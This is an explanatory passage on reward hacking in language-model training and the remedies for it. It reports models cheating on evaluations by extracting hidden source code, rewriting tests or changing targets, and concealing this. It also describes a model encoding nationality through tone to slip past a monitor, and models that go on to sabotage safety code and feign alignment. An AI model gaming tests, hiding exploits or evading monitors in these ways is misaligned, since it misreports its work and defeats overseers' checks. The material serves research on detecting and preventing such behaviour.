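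A plot can also miss a sudden change between two saved versions. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then collapsed abruptly. Frequent checks reduce this risk, but if a team checks 50 versions and keeps the one with the best audit score, some of that score will be luck, and the team has begun to optimise the audit as well. A final sample that was not used to choose the version gives a fairer estimate.

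### When cheating distorts a measure of ability

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. This figure reflects ability only if the model did the tasks it passed.

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before its release in June 2026. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software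 tests* adds that the model then tried to conceal what it had done.

The time horizon changed enormously depending on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

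METR's standard method counts them as failures. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the result puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven full-time working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in three and cheats in five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if evaluators exclude those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, so these tasks could be well above or well below it, depending on how evaluators score cheating.

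Each method also relies on a different assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, but the model may have used the exploit because it was easier. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative. In this evaluation, leaving them out left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative to METR. All three methods also depend on detecting the cheating, since an exploit that nobody notices counts as an honest success.

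METR still concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work and couldn't fully automate AI research, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). Without a reliable time horizon, METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Those scores could also be unreliable, because OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post.

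The difficulty has continued with later models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Evaluators can close the exploit and rerun the affected tasks to measure how well a model does the intended work. They should keep the original attempts if they want to know what the model could do to a poorly secured system, because extracting hidden source code is evidence of skill.

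## Choosing remedies and checking that they work

A designer who finds a gap between the reward and the intended objective can limit how hard the agent optimises, correct the reward, or change how far ahead the agent plans. The best choice depends on the exploit, since a padded answer that a reward model overrates needs a different fix from a program that rewrites its own tests.

### Limiting the optimisation

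The usual limit in RLHF is the KL penalty. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. For any prompt, the policy that maximises this gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a model starts by giving a concise answer 90% of the time and a padded one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the concise answer 1 and the padded one 2.

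| β | Padded answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |

A strong penalty keeps most answers concise, while a weak one hardly restrains the model. But the penalty would have the same effect if longer answers were truly better, because it doesn't account for whether a gain in reward is real. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues add in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that the penalty leaves the reward model's errors in place.

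In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of a KL penalty on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. After RLHF, the model's rate of sycophancy was 53.8% with the penalty and 67.6% without it, but its helpfulness score was also lower with the penalty, at 70.1 compared with 79.2.

Early stopping ends training before the true quality falls. It needs no change to the algorithm, but the designer needs a measure other than the reward to decide when to stop. In a summarisation experiment by Ono and colleagues, the gold score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats and then fell. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the fall, but the result would still have been worse than that of their own method.

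Early stopping also depends on frequent audits, because true performance doesn't always decline gradually. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy made the reward diverge from true performance only after long training. When the model learned to cheat on coding tests, its true performance fell abruptly below its pre-RLHF level.

Other measures of distance react more strongly to rare exploits. In the earlier example of catastrophic Goodhart, 0.1% of answers switched to a response with an original probability of one in a trillion, and the KL divergence was only 0.02 nats. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is

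average of (new probability / old probability) under the new policy − 1

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a χ² penalty on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. This penalty can catch a policy whose individual actions look ordinary but lead it to unusual states. However, these frequencies are much harder to calculate than the probabilities of single actions.

Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) is designed to keep the policy within the behaviour its data covers. Ono and colleagues measured how often the gold model rated a trained model's summaries higher than human-written ones. BSPO raised this win rate from 66.9% to 78.3% for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, but for a 3-billion-parameter model the rate was 63.1% with BSPO and 89.9% with ordinary training. The result for the larger model is less certain because the researchers ran BSPO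 on it only once.

### Correcting the reward

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores. Suppose five models give a bad answer scores of 3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The mean is 0.7 and the median is 0.2. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives about −0.45, which penalises the answer because the scores differ. But if all five models overrate the answer at 2, each of these methods also gives 2.

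Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models for three tasks: summarising online posts, answering as an assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five fine-tuning seeds on each of five language models that differed only in their pretraining seed. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on the first two tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

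Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so one model might score every answer to a prompt 100 points higher than another. This would make a median of their scores meaningless. The researchers therefore added a small penalty that pulled the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of 0.

Ensembles of reward models worked best when their members had different pretraining, but even those whose members differed only in fine-tuning beat single reward models. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. In each case, the reward models all shared the same preference, so combining their scores didn't correct it.

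*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure on school maths problems. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Ensembles also need more computation, and using smaller models to reduce it can give worse results. In Ono and colleagues' summarisation test with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an ensemble of three small reward models led to a win rate of 59.6%, compared with 66.9% for one larger reward model.

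Fresh human labels address a different weakness in the reward model, which learned from answers the policy no longer writes. As Ono and colleagues' policy moved away from its starting point under ordinary training, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current answers fell towards 50%, no better than guessing. Refitting the reward model on human comparisons of current answers gives it relevant examples. Without such updates, Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents learned only part of the game. Fresh labels take human time throughout training, and they don't help if people can't recognise the exploit.

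Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, instead of as a complete definition. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) introduced the method, which uses Bayes' rule:

P(true reward, given the written reward) ∝ P(written reward, given the true reward) × P(true reward)

The key assumption, according to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), is that designers tend to choose a written reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment. For example, a delivery robot might train in a garden that has only paths and lawns, with a reward formula that deducts 1 point per metre of path and 3 per metre of lawn but doesn't mention water. If the robot then reaches a pond in another garden and follows the formula literally, it loses no points for crossing the pond.

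With inverse reward design, the robot takes into account that the formula would have worked equally well in the training garden whether the penalty for crossing water was 0 or 100 points. If it assigns both equal probability, the expected penalty is 50 points, so it takes a detour along 20 metres of path. It could also ask the designer about ponds. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* describes this kind of extension and reports that inverse reward design reduced reward hacking in experiments.

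However, the method needs a model of the environment and a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. It also wouldn't have stopped the boat from circling in CoastRunners, because it assumes that the reward it is given produces good behaviour in the training environment, and the game's score didn't.

### Finding exploits and removing their reward

Beigi and colleagues' Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) searches for exploits before the main training begins. It trains a language model called the Hacker to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A classifier called the Auditor learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers using the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker also gets a higher reward for answers that the Auditor classifies as genuine, so training keeps pushing it toward exploits the Auditor misses.

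The main training then uses the reward

reward model's score × (Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

where γ sets the severity and isn't a discount factor. In a test set of high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine answers an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89. The Auditor's average probabilities were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer with the genuine averages would earn 0.72 and one with the exploit averages 0.04. The formula assumes positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a number near 0 would make an exploit more attractive.

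The researchers tested ARA on sycophancy, excessive length and cheating on visible coding tests. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Code gaming" is the share of programs that GPT-4 judged to be cheating, and the last column is the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Code gaming (%) | Passed hidden tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
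| Before RLHF | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| RLHF without a defence | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Ensemble | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| ARA | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

ARA reduced cheating most and kept nearly all the gain in helpfulness. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers helped less, which suggests the Auditor contributes more than the new examples alone. But 18.4% of programs still cheated, almost five times the rate before RLHF. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was only slightly better than chance at recognising code gaming. The method needs access to the reward model's activations and several extra stages of training, and it can miss exploits that come from faults in the human judgements.

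In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) work out what RLHF taught a finished model to value. They train a new reward model to pick out the finished model's answer from a set that also contains four answers from the model before RLHF. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of active features, to split each score into parts such as "repeats itself" or "refuses". They treat a feature as suspect if it contributes unusually heavily to the scores of known exploits.

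The designer can then retrain the model without the suspect features or subtract their points from the reward. If an answer gets 3 points from ordinary features and 2 from suspect ones, removing the suspect points would reduce its reward from 5 to 3. The designer could also subtract half of the suspect points again as a penalty, which would reduce the reward to 2.

In tests where the researchers knew the original reward model, the reconstructed scores had an average rank correlation of 0.865 with its scores. They then tested repairs on three problems: an artificial gap between proxy and gold rewards, overlong answers, and needless refusals. Subtracting suspect features reduced the gap from 1.86 to 0.41, while a KL penalty reduced it to 1.42. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model still refused harmful requests about as often. The method needs roughly 100 to 500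 labelled examples of an exploit, so it probably won't reveal unexpected ones.

Ono and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and reduce the influence of its least reliable judgements. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how large a change in the reward model's final layer would reverse the sign of an answer's advantage, and with it the direction of the update:

margin = size of the advantage / distance of the answer's features from the group's average

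weight = 1 − ε / margin

Here ε (epsilon) is the assumed error in the reward model. An answer with an advantage of 0.5 and a distance of 2 has a margin of 0.25. With ε = 0.1, its update gets a weight of 0.6. If its advantage were 0.1, the margin would be 0.05 and the weight −1, which would reverse the update. In some tests, the researchers set ε high enough to reverse 40% of the updates in each batch.

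For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on summarisation, the win rate rose from 21.0% with ordinary training to 60.0%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate was 66.0%, no better than with ordinary training and well below the 78.3% with BSPO. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the 3-billion-parameter model won 50.8% of comparisons, up from 42.3% with ordinary training but only slightly above its 47.9% before RLHF.

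SignCert-PO adds almost no training time, but it doesn't replace the KL penalty. With a very small penalty (β = 0.001), the gold score collapsed with or without it. The researchers also chose each method's settings by the gold model's win rate, so a designer with no gold model would have to tune them some other way.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Some exploits take several steps, each of which may look acceptable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing the agent's incentive to prepare them. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest

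immediate reward + approval

An overseer sets the approval by predicting how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent's discount factor γ is 0.

Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then a program to pass them. An overseer gives a reward of 0.9 for any correct tests, even trivial ones. The program will earn 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1 if they are trivial. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests, because they lead to a total reward of 1.9 instead of 1.5. Under MONA, both sets of tests earn 0.9, so the agent has no incentive to make them trivial.

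Like MONA, TAMER uses γ = 0 and relies on a person for foresight. But a TAMER trainer reacts while the agent acts, whereas a MONA overseer can study a stored action for as long as needed. TAMER trainers may also wait to see the outcome, as the Bowling trainers did. Approval in MONA must not depend on the observed outcome, because the agent could then earn approval by producing a misleading one. Potential-based shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best under the original reward, but MONA's approval is meant to change it.

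Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to write tests and then code. Because the model was already good at the task, they first prompted it to write incorrect solutions to leave room for improvement. In ten runs of each method, ordinary reinforcement learning led to simpler tests, higher scores on those tests and worse results on hidden ones. MONA used the same feedback but got lower measured scores and better hidden-test results.

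In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without mentioning nationality, then approved or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality always did. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for references to nationality gave almost no penalties. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

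The third test used a grid where the agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it saw a block go in. An agent that planned far ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block so that it could push both into the hole and collect the reward for each. An agent trained with MONA did not learn this. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent sometimes needed to plan more than one step ahead to do well. They could still find planning horizons long enough to finish the task but too short for the exploit.

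MONA failed when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model finished each application, and the result served as the approval. The agent learned to signal nationality to the copy. MONA also can't prevent an exploit that takes a single step, such as a flattering answer or a program that hard-codes the expected outputs.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good plans the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. In January 2025, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of that time and advised better monitoring first. MONA suits tasks where an unfamiliar strategy could do serious harm and people can judge each step in advance.

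### Comparing remedies in Countdown-Code

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies on a task where they could check success exactly. The model gets a few numbers and must combine them with basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It returns two files, one with the problem and its solution, and one with the test. The model can therefore solve the problem, or change the target or rewrite the test so that everything passes.

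The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 only if the arithmetic solves the original problem. An attempt counts as reward hacking if the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. For example, one model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It failed, so it changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The researchers also tried fine-tuning models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before the same reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed its test, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Several models that hadn't learned to hack without the fine-tuning now did, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% of its final attempts. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever hacked, so the effect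 depends on the model.

The fine-tuning data also influenced which exploit the models used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that hacked without fine-tuning, changed the target.

Khalifa and colleagues tried their remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models most prone to hacking.

| Remedy | Effect on true success |
|---|---|
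| Strict instruction not to cheat | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction not to cheat | Settled near 40% |
| Telling the model about the exploit during training | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for detected hacking | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing cheating examples before fine-tuning | Reached about 78%, the best result |

All of them brought the hacking rate below 20%, so a designer who looked only at that rate would have missed the collapse under the strict instruction.

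The penalty, p, reduces the reward for a hacked attempt from 1 to 1 − p. The researchers tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and larger penalties worked better. But even at 0.75, a hacked attempt gets a reward of 0.25, while an honest failure gets 0. Cheating therefore still has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on any problem the model would solve less than a quarter of the time. A penalty of 1 removes this advantage because a hacked attempt then gets 0.

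Filtering the data requires a reliable check of the true result only once, before training, while the penalty requires a check for hacks on every attempt. In Countdown-Code this is easy, because every hack involves editing a file and a program can compare the files. Elsewhere, detecting an exploit may be as hard as judging the whole task, which would make the penalty much less useful.

### How learned hacking spreads

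Training on Countdown-Code also made models cheat on other programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. The cheating solutions usually wrote the expected outputs into the program, a different exploit from rewriting the test, so the model had learned more than one trick. The strongest penalty reduced the rate to 15%. Another language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

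Hacking can spread beyond programming. After Beigi and colleagues trained their Hacker only on code gaming, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that Claude models which had learned to hack coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety-related code and pretended to share their trainers' aims.

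Telling a model about the exploit during training, as in the Countdown-Code table, is called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in four settings. The training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as code that works only on the given tests, and the designer removes this request before deployment. If the prompt already accounts for the behaviour, training is less likely to make it a general habit. The models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the desired skills. Prompts that produced more of the behaviour before training also gave better protection.

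The Anthropic study gives a strong reason to use inoculation. When the prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but this no longer led to other misconduct. One explanation is that exploiting a test also trains a model to disobey, but only when the exploit goes against its instructions.

Inoculation looks less useful in Countdown-Code because that study measures whether the model solves the problems. When the prompt described the exploit, models used it in nearly 100% of training attempts, so they got little practice at arithmetic. They almost stopped hacking once the researchers removed the description, but their rate of correct solutions had dropped somewhat. The study didn't measure sabotage or help for malicious users, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. A designer who can filter out the cheating examples should do that first. Inoculation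 is more useful when some hacking will probably remain and the main concern is what else the model might learn from it.

The protection may also depend on the wording of later prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Earlier work had found that this instruction reduced broader misbehaviour in standard tests, but the model still misbehaved under other system prompts, including a harmless one. A designer who uses inoculation should therefore test the model under many prompts.

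### A coding agent that passes more tests and solves fewer tasks

A team might train a coding agent on visible tests and find that its pass rate rises from 70% to 92%, while its success in a hidden audit falls from 60% to 45%.

The team should first check the audit by running it on solutions known to be correct. It should also check that the fall is larger than chance would explain. With 400 audited tasks each time, the difference has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a fall of 15 points is almost certainly real.

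The next step is to read roughly 100 attempts that passed the visible tests but failed the audit. Not all of them will be reward hacking, since a genuine attempt with a bug can produce the same result. The choice of remedy depends on what these attempts contain.

| What the team finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| Edited tests or task files | Make the files read-only and run the tests from a clean copy |
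| Expected outputs written into the program | Use new test inputs for every attempt |
| Trivial tests written by the agent | Stop rewarding the agent for passing its own tests |
| Ordinary bugs | Add tests for the missed cases, without a penalty |
| Tasks with no valid solution | Repair them or remove them from training |

Suppose 80 of the 100 attempts edited the test file. Making the file read-only closes this exploit, but the agent may still have learned to look for others. The team should search the fine-tuning data for similar edits, remove them, and retrain from a checkpoint that was not trained on them. If it can't do that, it should give every attempt that tries to edit the tests a reward no higher than that of an honest failure. It should leave the other settings alone, including the KL penalty, so that it can tell which change made the difference.

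Training against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable, because the agent may learn to hide what the monitor looks for. The audit results should therefore not be used in the reward, and the audit should cover more than edited files.

The team should judge the repair on tasks it didn't use to choose the changes. It should compare the repaired agent with one trained from the same starting version for the same number of steps but without the repair. A visible pass rate of 78% and an audited success rate of 72% would be a good result. The visible pass rate would be lower than before, but the agent would solve more tasks than it did at the start, and the gap between the two rates would have shrunk from 47 points to 6.

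If the agent stops editing tests but its audited success stays at 45%, the team has removed the exploit without restoring the skill, and the agent needs more training on tasks it can solve without the exploit. If audited success recovers, the team should give the agent a writable test file in an isolated environment and vary the instructions. If the agent leaves the file alone under every instruction, it has probably unlearned the exploit. If it edits the file under some instructions, the read-only setting was still what prevented the edits, and the team should retrain from clean data before anyone uses the agent where tests are writable.
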